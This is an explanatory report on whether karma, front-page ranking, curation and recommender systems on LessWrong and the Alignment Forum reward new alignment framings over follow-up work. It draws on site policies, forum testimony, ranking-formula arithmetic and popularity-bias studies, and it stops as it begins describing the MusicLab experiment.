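# Do karma and front-page attention on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum reward new alignment framings over follow-up work?

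## How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum give posts karma and attention

LessWrong is an online forum for essays and discussion about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009, and a nonprofit team that depends on donations now runs it. The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The two sites share user accounts, and every Alignment Forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong, where it competes for readers with all the other posts.

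Readers vote on posts, and a post's karma is the sum of those votes, with some counting for more than others. Karma helps determine how long a post stays in view on LessWrong's front page, and moderators pick a few posts a week for extra publicity. One criticism is that this system favours posts that introduce a new concept over posts that extend, test or correct an old one. No known study tests that criticism directly. The criticism matters because much of the conceptual work on alignment appears on these two sites, where readers, by voting, do part of the sorting that editors and referees do for a journal.

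A user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written, and the more karma a user has, the more their votes on other people's work count. At 50 karma, a user can moderate comments on their own personal posts, and at 2,000 they can also moderate comments on their front-page posts. Users whose work attracts many downvotes are automatically limited in how often they can post.

### Before the first vote

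Before readers see a new post, an automated detector checks it for text by large language models (LLMs, the systems behind AI chatbots) and rejects it if it scores above a threshold. Newcomers had long faced this check, and in early 2026 LessWrong's team announced that it would extend the check to established users and lower the threshold. Users must now put text that a model wrote or substantially rewrote inside a labelled block that names the model. They don't need to label light editing by a model, code, or facts, arguments and examples that they found with a model's help and then put into their own words.

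The last exemption matters most for follow-up work, because someone who has an AI agent rerun another person's experiment can publish the result without a label if they write it up themselves. One user objected that the policy would still treat careful automated alignment research the same as junk. A moderator answered that the models of the time could not produce such research cheaply enough for the loss to matter. That judgement was about early 2026 and may not hold for later models.

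Moderators then class the post as either a front-page post or a personal blogpost. A front-page post has to be broadly relevant to the site's main interests, timeless (so not about recent events), and an attempt to explain rather than persuade. Anything else is a personal blogpost, which can be about almost any subject, including divisive ones and community affairs. The default list leaves out personal blogposts, so to find them a reader has to tick a box, open the archive of all posts or visit the author's profile. LessWrong's *Site Meta*, an index of posts about the site, lists the team's guide to the two classes as published on 31 May 2019. At least once, a moderator moved a post back to personal status after a colleague had put it on the front page, and noted that the team was still debating whether the test should be timelessness or distance from politics.

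None of the three criteria mentions novelty. A rebuttal of one post may fit "explain, don't persuade" less well than an essay that names a general phenomenon, but that is a guess about how moderators decide. A replication of an experiment should pass easily.

Earlier guidance was less neutral. When the present version of the site was in open beta, LessWrong's front-page guidelines put "Usefulness, novelty, and fun" first in a list of things to aim for. LessWrong also discouraged crowded topics because it is harder to say something new about them. The critics can fairly cite this as evidence of what the site's founders wanted at the time, but the evidence is limited. "Crowded" meant widely discussed in public, which hardly describes a technical dispute about alignment. In the same guidelines, LessWrong also asked for an archive of accumulated knowledge and praised incremental progress towards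 clearer statements of belief.

### What a vote is worth

Each post starts with an automatic vote from its author. In LessWrong's *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), the team reduced the automatic vote on authors' own comments to a weak one but kept a strong one for posts. Other readers can cast a weak vote (one click) or a strong vote (click and hold), up or down. Both kinds of vote count for more as the voter's karma rises, but the strength of a strong vote rises much more steeply. The figures below are selected from LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, as it stood after an April 2024 edit.

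| Voter's karma | Points per weak vote | Points per strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A new author's post starts at 1 point, and a post by an author with 25,000 karma starts at 10. If ten other newcomers each give the new author's post a weak upvote, it reaches 11. One strong upvote from a user with 25,000 karma would also add 10 points. The site's source code is public, and the developers have changed these numbers before. Until February 2020, a weak vote could be worth 3 points.

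The LessWrong team intended votes to carry unequal weight. When it introduced strong votes in 2018, its members argued that a plain count of satisfied readers would reward clickbait and posts that nobody objects to, and that people who had contributed most to the site's ideas should have more say. Karma therefore measures approval, weighted towards the taste of long-standing, productive members. This weighting could reinforce itself if framing posts earn more karma and the people who write them also prefer to read them, because those writers would gain heavier votes and use them to raise the karma of later framing posts. The voting rules alone can't show whether either condition holds, and both remain open questions.

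The team asks users to use an upvote to mean "I want to see more of this". A reader can follow this broad standard faithfully and upvote an essay that they find stimulating but probably wrong, or pass over a careful negative result because one such result is enough for them. Posts have a single score, while comments have a second pair of buttons for agreement and disagreement, which the team added as an experiment in 2022. A reader can therefore upvote a comment as worth having while marking it as mistaken.

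Posts from the Alignment Forum have a second score, Alignment Forum karma, marked with an omega sign. Only users with voting rights on that forum can change it. Their votes also change the post's ordinary LessWrong karma, while other users' votes change only the LessWrong karma. Because some votes count toward both scores, high scores on both are not independent signs of approval. A gap between them is more informative, since it may show that alignment researchers and the wider readership saw the post differently.

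### Where readers find the post

For most of the current site's history, the front page was a single list of recent posts, ranked by a formula from the technology site Hacker News that moved posts up for karma and down for age. A commenter in 2024 counted about 15 rows in the list, and a user who looked at the archive in early 2026 counted 507 accepted posts for February, or about 18 a day. Not all of those were front-page posts, but the list is too short to show everything, and a post that attracts few votes in its first hours drops out of sight.

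A post's topic also affects its ranking. Users can raise or lower the karma that the formula credits to posts with a given tag. By default, the site boosts posts about rationality and "world modeling" (how the world works). The developers added these boosts when AI posts were at risk of crowding out other topics. As a result, an alignment post usually needs somewhat more karma than an essay on reasoning to rank as high, whether it offers a new framing or follows up on earlier work.

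Since 2024 karma and age have governed only part of what a logged-in reader sees. A developer on the team, Ruby (2024), in *Take the wheel, Shoggoth!*, announced the first site-wide trial of a recommender system on 23 April of that year. A few months later the team made a mixed list the default, as it explained in LessWrong's *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. Half of the mixed list comes from the old formula. The other half consists of posts that the recommender picks for the individual reader, and the team set quotas for it by age:

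- 50% older than a year
- 30% between 30 days and a year old
- 20% less than 30 days old

About four in ten posts on the whole list are therefore more than a month old. The team's reason was that the old formula gave people a strong incentive to discuss the latest posts, while much of the site's best writing was years old. New framings and follow-up work can now both reach new readers long after their first week.

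Before the team imposed those quotas, readers in the test group clicked on posts 20–30% more often than the control group. The developers found that the recommender had increased clicks by showing readers the most clickbait-like titles in the archive. Votes did not help correct this preference for clickbait. LessWrong's developer reported that people vote rarely, vote on clickbait at least as much as on newer posts, and vote much less on older posts. This is a reason to doubt that LessWrong's voters reliably correct for what draws their clicks, but a catchy title is not necessarily a new concept, and the developer gave no figures for posts about alignment.

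LessWrong now has a personalised feed below its list of posts. Ruby (2025), in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* announced it on 28 May 2025, and LessWrong's team later gave it to all users in place of Recent Discussion, a chronological stream of new comments. The feed mixes posts, comment threads and short notes, and favours people the reader follows. There is also a strictly chronological version limited to those people. The announcement argued for the feed partly on the grounds that, in a list of posts, readers see only the title, karma and author's name until they open a post or hover over it. They can therefore see a memorable new term in the title but not the care that went into a replication. The feed shows some of the text, which ought to reduce this difference, though nobody has published a measurement of the effect.

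Readers who test or correct a post often do so in the comments, where the display order can make their contributions less visible. By default, the highest-scoring comments appear first. One user complained that this discourages late contributions, because early comments keep the top places and go on collecting votes there. The oldest posts date from before the site had threaded replies, so their comments run from oldest to newest, and a note that a finding failed to replicate appears at the very end. When a reader raised this in 2024, the team said it would probably try a different order. Recent Discussion showed new comments on old posts simply because they were new, whereas in the personalised feed they have to compete with other content for a place.

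Moderators also curate about three front-page posts a week, which they mark with a star, place at the top of the list and email to subscribers. In January 2025 the mailing list had more than 30,000 subscribers, and typically over half of them opened the email, so curation can put a post in front of 15,000 people regardless of its rank. In the annual Review, users nominate, assess and vote on posts that are at least a year old.

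### Framing posts and follow-up posts

A framing post's main contribution is a new concept, a new name or a new way of dividing up a problem. *Simulators*, which the pseudonymous writer janus published in 2022, is a clear example. It proposed thinking of a language model as a simulator that can produce many different characters, instead of as a single agent with its own goals. Readers mainly take away that distinction and the vocabulary for it.

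A follow-up post mainly extends, tests or corrects an earlier idea. For example, in 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He tried to reproduce a result from the AI company Anthropic about splitting a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and reported how well it held up.

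Many posts both offer a new framing and follow up on earlier work. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is a correction because it disputes the common assumption that an AI system trained by reinforcement will come to want reward. It also offers a replacement picture, in which reward chisels habits of thought into the system. One way to classify such posts is to remove the new vocabulary and see whether the main point survives. By that test Turner's post is a follow-up, because its objection holds without the chisel metaphor. A reader who valued it for the new picture would reasonably disagree. Any count of framings and follow-ups should list these mixed posts separately and check whether the result changes when they are counted as one or the other.

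A framing post can also have influence that karma does not measure. The moderator who wrote the 2026 policy on AI text said that a curated post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, had substantially informed his thinking. That post argued that readers want contact with the mind behind the words, and that a model's text has no such mind behind it. The moderator was not sure that the claim about models was right, but he adopted the norm anyway, and the post's framing became part of the site's rules.

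### What the criticism would have to show

The complaint that the forums reward framings over follow-up work combines three claims, about exposure, readers' preferences and authors. Any of them could be false even if the others were true.

The exposure claim is that framing posts reach more readers. This might be because their titles attract clicks, they need less background, their authors are better known, or moderators curate them more often. They could then earn more karma even if readers don't like them better. For example, if a framing post reaches 2,000 readers and 4% give it a one-point upvote, it gets 80 points. A follow-up post that reaches 600 readers and gets the same upvote from 10% of them gets only 60, even though its readers were 2.5 times as likely to upvote it.

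The claim about preferences is that readers who see both kinds of post upvote the framing post more. Checking this requires knowing how many people saw each post, which the karma score doesn't show. In the discussion under the 2018 update, one commenter pointed out that if everybody votes on merit alone, the total reflects quality multiplied by readership. Some users try to compensate by voting towards the score they think a contribution deserves. One of them described two comments that both seemed worth about 10 points, and said he might strong-downvote the one at 18 and leave the other alone. A downvote therefore doesn't always signal dislike. Such voting also lowers the scores of widely read posts, so a difference in karma may understate a difference in exposure.

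Exposure and preference are also hard to separate because votes and exposure reinforce each other. Early votes move a post up the list, where more people read it and vote for it. A large karma gap in favor of framing posts could therefore grow from a small initial preference for them, or from a small initial advantage in exposure without any preference.

The forums shape research in the way critics fear only if people write more framing posts, or fewer follow-up posts, because of how much karma and attention each kind gets. The team does intend karma to affect behaviour. In the same 2018 discussion, a team member called it a positive incentive for posting, and one user said he watched his total to see how close he was to the next increase in voting power. But people can want more karma without changing their research to get it. A researcher may publish a replication because a paper or a job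 depends on it, and accept a low score. Others may give up on follow-up work because they believe, even mistakenly, that nobody will read it.

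## What forum writers and voters say karma rewards

Writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum disagree about what earns karma. Several say quick, readable posts do better than careful ones. One says attacks on other people's ideas do best, and another thinks critics get more credit on the Alignment Forum than in academic journals.

### Complaints from writers

Steven Byrnes (2024), a former physicist who now works on AI alignment, made the most specific complaint in the comments under his own post, *Some (problematic) aesthetics of what constitutes good work in academia*. He had just spent about a month of full-time work on two posts about social status, which got 71 and 36 karma. He then wrote three short posts in a few hours each, which got 57, 60 and 121. He thought the slow posts did worse because they had a lot of technical detail and were less fun to read. He said a writer who wanted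 karma should pick a catchy title, join a current controversy, confirm what readers already believe and avoid mentioning AI, because the front page ranked AI posts lower by default. He also had the impression that the rigour journal referees like, such as a thorough literature review, lowers a post's karma.

This is mainly a claim about readers' preferences, and five scores support it only weakly. The quick posts averaged 79 and the slow ones 54, but the quick average drops to 59 without the post about academia, which scored 121. Byrnes conceded that this post played to beliefs popular on the site. Comparing quick posts with slow ones also doesn't separate new framings from follow-up work, because a new framing can take a month to write too.

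Byrnes said that karma didn't steer his research. He took on month-long projects because they advanced his research agenda, and he was proud of several posts with very low scores. He advised other writers to ignore karma too. Someone replied that this was hard, since most writers care how many people read their work and karma affects that a lot.

*Improving on the Karma System*, a 2021 LessWrong post, suggested a reason why difficult posts might get less karma. Some readers skim and vote on everything, while others think a post through before they vote. The skimmers cast far more votes, so posts that please at first glance rise above subtler ones. The author admitted to a nagging sense, when writing, that a text ought to be shorter and snappier even when the longer version was more accurate. That is first-hand evidence that expected reactions can affect how someone writes, though it doesn't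 show that they affect which research someone does. The argument about skimmers would also apply to difficult new theories, not just difficult corrections.

The author wanted to replace karma with a five-star quality rating. The five suggested criteria included correctness and interestingness, which the author explained as pointing in novel and useful directions. So even a reform meant to favour slower thought would have explicitly rewarded novelty. In April 2026, *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* returned to the subject and linked to the proposal. The post earned 174 points, so complaints about the voting system can be popular.

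Alex Turner, who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*, had a different complaint. In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, he said that alignment theorists often use words like "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" to shield their ideas from any test. He saw little point in engaging with the site because, he said, some readers would dismiss any experiment that came before an AI takeoff, and if he refuted one of their philosophical arguments they would switch to another. This bears on the claim about authors, but he was discouraged by other people's refusal to change their minds, and not necessarily by low karma.

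One person replied to assure Turner that many less vocal readers were listening and changing their views. Others defended the theorists, arguing that if a dangerous AI would look safe until it was too late, the theory predicts a lack of early warning signs. The response was that a theory compatible with anything that happens before the disaster should lose credibility relative to one that makes sharper predictions.

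Turner also said that people kept telling him most of the field had already understood that reward is not the optimization target. Another user in the thread traced both of his post's main points back to 2019. Either the post was less new than Turner thought, or readers accepted his correction and then denied that anyone had needed it, which is a risk for anyone who corrects a common mistake.

Readers of these forums often find it hard to tell whether an idea is new. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* notes that academic publications require a related work section and that posts on the two forums generally lack one. Its author used to press for such sections but gave up because requiring them did little to make people learn the literature. In a discussion about the state of the alignment field, one user wanted the forums to give karma to people who link a new post to earlier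 versions of the same idea. The user said that searches usually miss these versions because writers use completely different terms for essentially the same thought. Another user liked the idea but thought that software would have to do most of the work, since experts have little time to read. The first user's request implies that such linking now earns little karma, though that user gave no examples of links that readers had ignored.

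### Attacks on old ideas and proposals of new ones

*Challenges with breaking into MIRI-style research* makes a complaint that partly contradicts the usual criticism. The post says that theoretical alignment work of the kind done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has no equivalent of getting a paper through peer review, and that popularity and accessibility distort upvotes more than they distort peer review.

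In the comments, one researcher said that people working in a field without agreed foundations can either find what is wrong with somebody else's paradigm or find a useful new one, and that the forum rewards attacks much more than new paradigms. An attack that mainly corrects an older idea is follow-up work, so by this account the forum rewards one kind of follow-up more than new framings.

The same researcher also complained that people on the forum rarely build on each other's results, as scientists and engineers normally do, and compared them to crabs in a bucket. This complaint fits the usual criticism. Follow-up work that refutes an idea may fare very differently from work that extends one, and a count that combines the two could miss the difference.

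The researcher published mainly elsewhere but also posted constructive work on the forum, and had evidently read many of the attacks, but gave no karma scores. Another commenter offered an explanation that doesn't involve karma, which is that people who do MIRI-style research have no shared standards for judging it, and most of them think most of the others are going about it the wrong way. A field like that would produce plenty of attacks under any voting system.

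### Writers who defend karma

Under Byrnes's post, a commenter with 23 years in academic psychology and neuroscience argued that the Alignment Forum rewards criticism better than journals do. In the commenter's account, a scientist who criticizes a prominent theory in a journal annoys everyone who likes the theory and gets little in return unless the paper is very good. On the Alignment Forum, the critic can publish at any length and get visible credit through karma. This argument depends on the voters being a closed community of experts, so the commenter didn't extend it to LessWrong. The commenter argued from the forum's design and gave no example of a correction that had scored well.

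Rohin Shah did get a correction in the same thread by commenting, without needing a high-scoring post of his own. Byrnes had cited a 2020 paper by Shah, Stuart Russell and colleagues as a small conceptual point that academic conventions had inflated to 22 pages. Shah replied that the main text would have been about as long as a blog post for the same readers. Byrnes thanked him and added a correction to the post.

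Byrnes mainly criticized academia, which he said also values novelty too much. By his account, reviewers panned the Shah paper mostly because it wasn't surprising enough. He also quoted an interview in which the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky described a researcher who re-examined the whole literature on imprisonment and crime. The researcher reached a different conclusion from the one the papers' abstracts suggested, and many journals then rejected the work. If the forums undervalue follow-up work, academic journals may undervalue it at least as much.

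Several people who answered *Improving on the Karma System* wanted to keep karma as it was. One said that a simple score gives a little useful guidance and that anything more complicated would distract from the content. Another expected that drawing more attention to any metric would tempt people to game it, and said this had rarely happened with karma. Both defended karma as a rough guide, but neither claimed that it rewards careful work. A user with mixed feelings about LessWrong praised Turner for contrary views and Byrnes for well-researched posts, so at least one reader valued two of the complainants for the kind of work they thought the site neglected.

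### How voters say they decide

Voters who explain their habits seldom mention novelty. One voter in *Essay-Question Poll Voting* does, asking whether a post contains new ideas or retreads old ones, whether its arguments are good, and whether the writer has done something or merely "obsessed on empty puzzles". By these criteria, a replication would lose marks for retreading old ideas but gain them because its writer had done something.

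More often, voters talk about the score a post already has. Rafael Harth, in *Do you vote based on what you think total karma should be*, admitted to having strong-downvoted a good post that would have earned a weak upvote at a lower score. Harth asked other users whether they also voted towards a total that they thought a post deserved. A later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, summed up the poll: opinions were strong on both sides, and a majority considered the current score sometimes but not always. Individual voters described a range of rules:

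- One votes on a simple reaction while the score is between 1 and about 25, and thinks about what the total should be only outside that range.
- Another expects a lot from a post that already has 50 points, and upvotes it only if it does better than that.
- A member of LessWrong's team, speaking for himself, is less inclined to upvote something he likes if other people have already rewarded it enough.
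- Mark Xu will downvote an unhelpful answer to a question as far as zero, but goes lower only if the answer seems harmful.

Voting towards a target score should weaken the feedback between votes and exposure, because people who vote this way stop upvoting or start downvoting once a post's score passes the level they think is fair.

Suppose 80 people would give a framing post a one-point upvote and 60 would do the same for a follow-up post, only because more people saw the framing post. If they all vote, the scores are 80 and 60. Now suppose half of each post's voters won't push it above 50, and they arrive evenly mixed with the rest. Both posts reach 50, after which only every other person upvotes, so they finish at 65 and 55, and the gap has halved. Target voting like this would also shrink a gap caused by a real preference for framings, so a small difference in karma is weak evidence that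 no preference exists.

A user called jimmy defended voting towards a target score. He argued that if everyone votes this way, the score settles at the median target, where as many voters want it higher as want it lower (assuming equal votes that people can revise). If everyone ignores the current score, a post that all readers find barely worth an upvote can beat one that half of them find enormously important.

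Another user replied with the example of a post that 45% of readers love and 55% find mediocre. If readers voted to move the post towards a target score, the majority would hold it at a mediocre one, whereas if they voted only on their own opinion, the 45% would upvote and most of the others would abstain. A specialised correction could easily be this sort of post, and its score would then depend on whether readers who get nothing from it vote. Harth usually abstains in that situation because other people may have got more out of the post.

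In *Karma votes blind to or accounting for score*, one commenter argued that target voting, where people vote to move a post's score toward what they think it deserves, helps good posts that are hard to evaluate. When people ignore the score, a post that many readers can easily recognise as good gets an upvote from each of them. Target voting limits that advantage, which should help a technical follow-up compete with an accessible framing.

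But the order of votes then matters. Another commenter imagined five people who simply like an article and five who like it but think it deserves no more than 5 points. The article ends at 5 if the first group votes first, and at 10 if the second group does. Some users also object on principle, especially to downvoting things they like. A contributor to *How should EA Forum readers vote on comments, posts, tags* called target voting uncooperative because it cancels other people's votes.

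### Limits of testimony

Writers are likely to remember their own careful posts that did poorly better than those that did reasonably well. Byrnes at least gave scores for both his quick and his slow posts, but he chose the examples himself. Writers who stopped posting follow-up work because nobody read it are also less likely to still be on the forum to say so. Byrnes published his post in March 2024, a month before LessWrong began testing its recommender system, so posts may fare differently now.

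Few of these remarks separate novelty from other things that raise a score. Byrnes and *Improving on the Karma System* mostly complained about readability. A commenter in *Forum karma overrates some posts* pointed out that topic matters too, because a post that interests only part of the audience tends to score lower.

An author's fame could also produce the pattern critics see. *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* complained that giving some users heavier votes teaches everyone that the big names are always right. A reply objected that the post gave no evidence of harm from the weighting. A fair test of the criticism would compare framings and follow-ups that are by the same author, on similar subjects and about equally easy to read, but none of these writers made that comparison.

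## How vote ranking treats posts that need prior reading

A follow-up post could earn less karma than a framing post because fewer readers are able to judge it, even if readers judge both fairly and nobody cares about novelty. The writers who complained about karma mostly blamed readers' tastes instead.

### The argument from audience size

A reader who doesn't vote adds nothing to a post's karma, whether they disliked the post or couldn't follow it. A framing post usually explains its own concept, so most people who open it can form an opinion. Readers need to know the earlier work to judge a follow-up post, and many who don't will leave without voting. If the same number of people open each post, and the same share of those able to judge it upvote it, the follow-up gets fewer votes. The front page then shows the follow-up to fewer people, which reduces its votes further.

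Suppose 300 people open each post, and 20% of those who can judge it give it a one-point upvote. All 300 can judge the framing post, so it gets 60 votes. Only a fifth of them, 60 people, can judge the follow-up, so it gets 12. All 60 would have to upvote the follow-up for it to match the framing post. The follow-up has a better chance when upvotes are rarer. If only 4% of readers upvote the framing post, the follow-up can match it with upvotes from 20% of the readers who can judge it.

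Follow-ups don't always have small audiences. Many people can judge a correction to a famous post because they have read the original. Readers may also upvote a post they can't judge, perhaps because it looks rigorous or they trust the author. And a larger audience can cast more downvotes. If 55 people upvote a framing post and 45 downvote it, it ends at 10 points, behind a follow-up with 12 upvotes and no downvotes.

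The argument does not depend on novelty. A new framing that requires unfamiliar mathematics should do as badly as an equally demanding follow-up, and a correction that anyone can understand should do as well as an accessible framing. The argument therefore supports the critics only to the extent that follow-up posts on these forums need more prior reading than new framings do.

### The same complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum

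The Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, runs on LessWrong's public code and also uses karma to sort its front page. Two members of its team argued that karma overrates posts that interest everybody. The ten highest-scoring posts from 2022 were all about the effective altruism community, although community posts received less than a third of the year's karma.

Their explanation was that readers specialise in different causes, such as global health or animal welfare, but have the community in common. Most votes are upvotes, so a post that more people feel able to vote on usually scores higher. They related this to bikeshedding, which means spending more time on trivial questions than on hard ones because everyone has an opinion about the trivial ones. In their example, an author gets a little appreciation for a post about a problem with randomized trials,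 then a lot of karma for a quick post about the site's font. After this happens enough times, the author may start to believe that the community cares more about fonts.

The figures for 2022 fit this explanation, but readers also had good reason to care about community news that year because FTX, a crypto exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement, collapsed. The font example is hypothetical, so it illustrates how karma might change what authors write but isn't evidence that it has.

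Several commenters defended karma. One said that a high score helps general readers find accessible, interesting posts, and that most readers will never be qualified to assess a specialised post. In this commenter's view, karma has few false positives but many false negatives, because a good post may score low if it is technical or if few people see it. If so, a replication's low score is weak evidence about its quality, but its author may still take it as a judgement of the work.

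Another commenter objected that the team hadn't named any posts that karma overrated or any good posts that lost visibility too soon. The audience-size argument also lacks examples. It explains how a good follow-up could score badly, but someone still has to find such posts and show that they deserved higher scores.

A third reader admitted to reading mostly community posts, because they take less energy, but giving almost all their upvotes to technical ones. If many people voted like this, a demanding post could rank higher than the size of its audience suggests.

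The forum's remedies mostly treated posts differently by topic. The team considered moving community posts to a separate section, and the site already ranked them lower by default. A commenter pointed out that changing the front page would not change authors' incentives while community posts still brought them more karma, and suggested that votes on those posts could count for less. Neither remedy would help follow-up work much on LessWrong, where a framing post and a follow-up about alignment are likely to share an AI tag. Another proposal was to compare each post with others under each of its tags and rank it by its median standing. With narrow enough tags, a replication would compete mainly with posts for the same specialists, though authors could then gain by choosing obscure tags.

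### From votes to a place on the front page

Before any penalties, the Hacker News formula that LessWrong borrowed amounts to this, according to the code in *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009):

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

On LessWrong, karma takes the place of the vote count. Because of the 0.8 exponent, each extra vote adds a little less than the one before, so five times as many votes multiply the score by only about 3.6. The exponent on age is larger, so every post eventually sinks. When a post's age and votes both double, the top of the fraction is multiplied by about 1.7 and the bottom by about 3.5, which roughly halves the score.

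Hacker News also multiplies many scores by a penalty. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) compared the formula with live rankings and concluded that constant penalties decided which story came first. Articles with "NSA" in the title appeared to have their scores multiplied by 0.4, and articles from many well-known websites also seemed to be penalized automatically.

Suppose the framing post and the follow-up from the earlier example are both ten hours old. Including their authors' own votes, they have 61 and 13 one-point votes. Under the Hacker News formula, the framing post scores about 0.302 and the follow-up about 0.083, a ratio of 3.6. If the framing post received no more votes, its score would fall to 0.083 when it was about 22.5 hours old.

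During those extra hours, more people see the framing post and some upvote it. It gained 6 votes an hour in its first ten hours. If it then gains 3 an hour, its score falls to 0.083 only after about 32 hours, having gained about 67 more votes. At the original pace it would take nearly 47 hours. Some slowdown is realistic. Social Protocols' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News*, a proposal based on several months of voting data, notes that stories attract upvotes at a lower rate once many users have seen them.

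LessWrong's settings may differ from those of Hacker News, so the table below recalculates the example with other settings. It assumes that neither post gets any votes after ten hours. The third row uses an older version of the Hacker News formula. The last row includes a hypothetical bonus that a site might give to every front-page post.

| Settings | Framing post's score as a multiple of the follow-up's at 10 hours | Age at which the framing post falls to the follow-up's 10-hour score |
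|---|---|---|
| Hacker News: exponents 0.8 and 1.8 | 3.6 | 22.5 hours |
| No exponent on votes, 1.8 on age | 5.0 | 27.3 hours |
| No exponent on votes, 1.4 on age | 5.0 | 35.9 hours |
| Hacker News, plus 10 points for both posts | 2.5 | 18.1 hours |

The framing post scores much higher than the follow-up in every row. An equal bonus for both posts narrows the relative gap because it raises the score of the post with fewer votes by a larger proportion. If only the framing post got the 10 points, for instance because moderators had curated it, its score would be 4.1 times the follow-up's.

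The formula also disadvantages posts that take a long time to read. A post with 13 votes at two hours has the same score as one with about 143 votes at ten hours. Someone who has to read an earlier paper before judging a follow-up may vote too late to keep it in view. In a LessWrong discussion about a post that got little attention, one user said that titles and opening paragraphs largely determine the first burst of readers. The user added that good posts with weak openings still find an audience, but more slowly and by word of mouth.

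### When ranking by popularity helps

Ranking by votes can still be useful, since readers don't have time to examine every post. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, used a simple model to work out when popularity helps the best items rise. Simulated users choose items one at a time from a fixed number of items, each with a random quality between 0 and 1. A user chooses by popularity with probability β, and otherwise chooses an item with probability proportional to its quality.

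A user who goes by popularity chooses the item at rank r with a probability proportional to r^−α, where α represents the effort of exploring beyond the top of the list. If α is 0, rank makes no difference. If α is 1, the tenth item is a tenth as likely to be chosen as the first, and if α is 2, it is a hundredth as likely. For each combination of α and β, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a million choices each.

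The average quality of the chosen items was about 0.67 when users ignored popularity and about 0.5, no better than picking at random, when they relied on it alone. Some mixtures produced higher quality than either. The best result came with α at 1 and β at about 0.4, so that users relied on popularity for about four choices in ten and still looked some way down the list.

With a very low α, popularity only lowered average quality, because users who chose by popularity picked good and bad items almost equally often. With a high α, users concentrated on whichever items happened to lead early, and the ranking settled before better items could overtake them. As an example of how much luck can matter on Hacker News, Social Protocols cite a story that got 6 votes in total from its first two submissions and 437 from its third.

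Popularity always made the final ranking a less accurate guide to quality, though only slightly when β was low. With a high α, the errors were mainly at the top of the ranking. Items that did not become popular early were chosen almost entirely for their quality, so their relative order stayed accurate. If LessWrong's front page worked like this, karma might be a fair way to compare two neglected follow-ups but greatly exaggerate the difference between either of them and a popular framing post.

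However, quality in the model is the probability that a user picks an item without knowing how popular it is. A post that few readers can judge therefore has low quality, even if specialists think highly of it. If only a fifth of readers are qualified to judge a follow-up, and 90% of them but nobody else would choose it, its quality is 0.18. A framing post that 40% of all readers would choose has a quality of 0.4. A ranking that works well in the model would put the framing post first, so even the best settings for α and β would not remove the disadvantage of a small audience.

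The model also has no new arrivals and no penalty for age. On LessWrong, the age penalty eventually moves even an undeserving post off the top of the list, which limits how long an early lead can last. LessWrong's team could check how closely the site resembles the high-α case by measuring how often readers open posts at each position, as Nematzadeh and colleagues recommend for social media.

### What could offset a small audience

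One proposed alternative is to rank posts by the probability that a random user would upvote them. Miller (2015), in *Ranking News Items With Upvotes*, estimates this probability from a story's age and number of votes. He assumes that users reload the site at random moments, at an average rate λ, so the share who have loaded the page by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Dividing the votes by the number of those users gives a rough estimate of the probability.

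Social Protocols proposed a measure that also accounts for a story's position. It divides the story's votes by the number an average story would have received at the same ranks and times. If an average post would have received 30 votes from the exposure in the example, the framing post's 60 votes give it a rate of 2 and the follow-up's 12 give it 0.4.

Both methods correct for unequal exposure, so they would remove the benefit a framing post gets from staying near the top. But they count everyone who could have seen the post, including people who couldn't judge it, so the original five-to-one difference remains. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested using the share of votes that are upvotes, because a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes now scores the same as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. That would leave out people who abstained, but it would also lower the rank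 of controversial posts, which may well include corrections to popular ideas.

LessWrong's weighted votes could help follow-up work if the people who understand it have high karma. Suppose a weak vote is worth 2 points from each of the 60 specialists in the example and 1 point from everyone else. Excluding authors' own votes, the framing post gets 72 points and the follow-up 24, so the framing post's lead shrinks from 5:1 to 3:1. If the specialists save their strong votes, worth 6 points each, for the follow-up, both posts get 72. If they strongly upvote both, the framing post leads by 120 to 72. Vote power can therefore make up for a small audience, but only if specialists use their strong votes selectively.

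Alignment Forum karma excludes votes from general readers, but even an alignment researcher may not know the work a post follows up on.

Moderators can also override the ranking. Hacker News staff pick overlooked submissions for a "second chance queue" that lifts them onto the front page. *Randomize HN* (2013) argues that this works better than boosting submissions at random, because people can recognise the interesting ones. *The Featured Page* announced a similar experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum, with a homepage of posts chosen by the forum's team alongside the usual list of new and upvoted posts. Whether this helps follow-up work depends on who chooses the posts and whether they can judge that work.

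LessWrong's recommender could, in principle, reduce the problem by showing a replication to the people who read the original post. It draws on what each user has clicked on, read to the end and voted for, and LessWrong's team introduced it partly because authors were becoming more specialised. If half of the 300 readers in the example could judge the follow-up, instead of a fifth, it would get 30 votes instead of 12.

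## Experiments that changed votes or gave awards at random

Researchers have measured how much an early lead helps by assigning it at random to songs, news posts and comments, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern ran a small experiment of this kind on LessWrong. Other experimenters gave authors upvotes or awards at random and looked at what they wrote next.

These researchers tested whether small early advantages grow and whether writers respond to rewards, and the criticism of LessWrong assumes both. None of the researchers compared new framings with follow-up work.

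### The same songs in eight markets

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands for an experiment known as MusicLab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The 14,341 participants, who came mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it.

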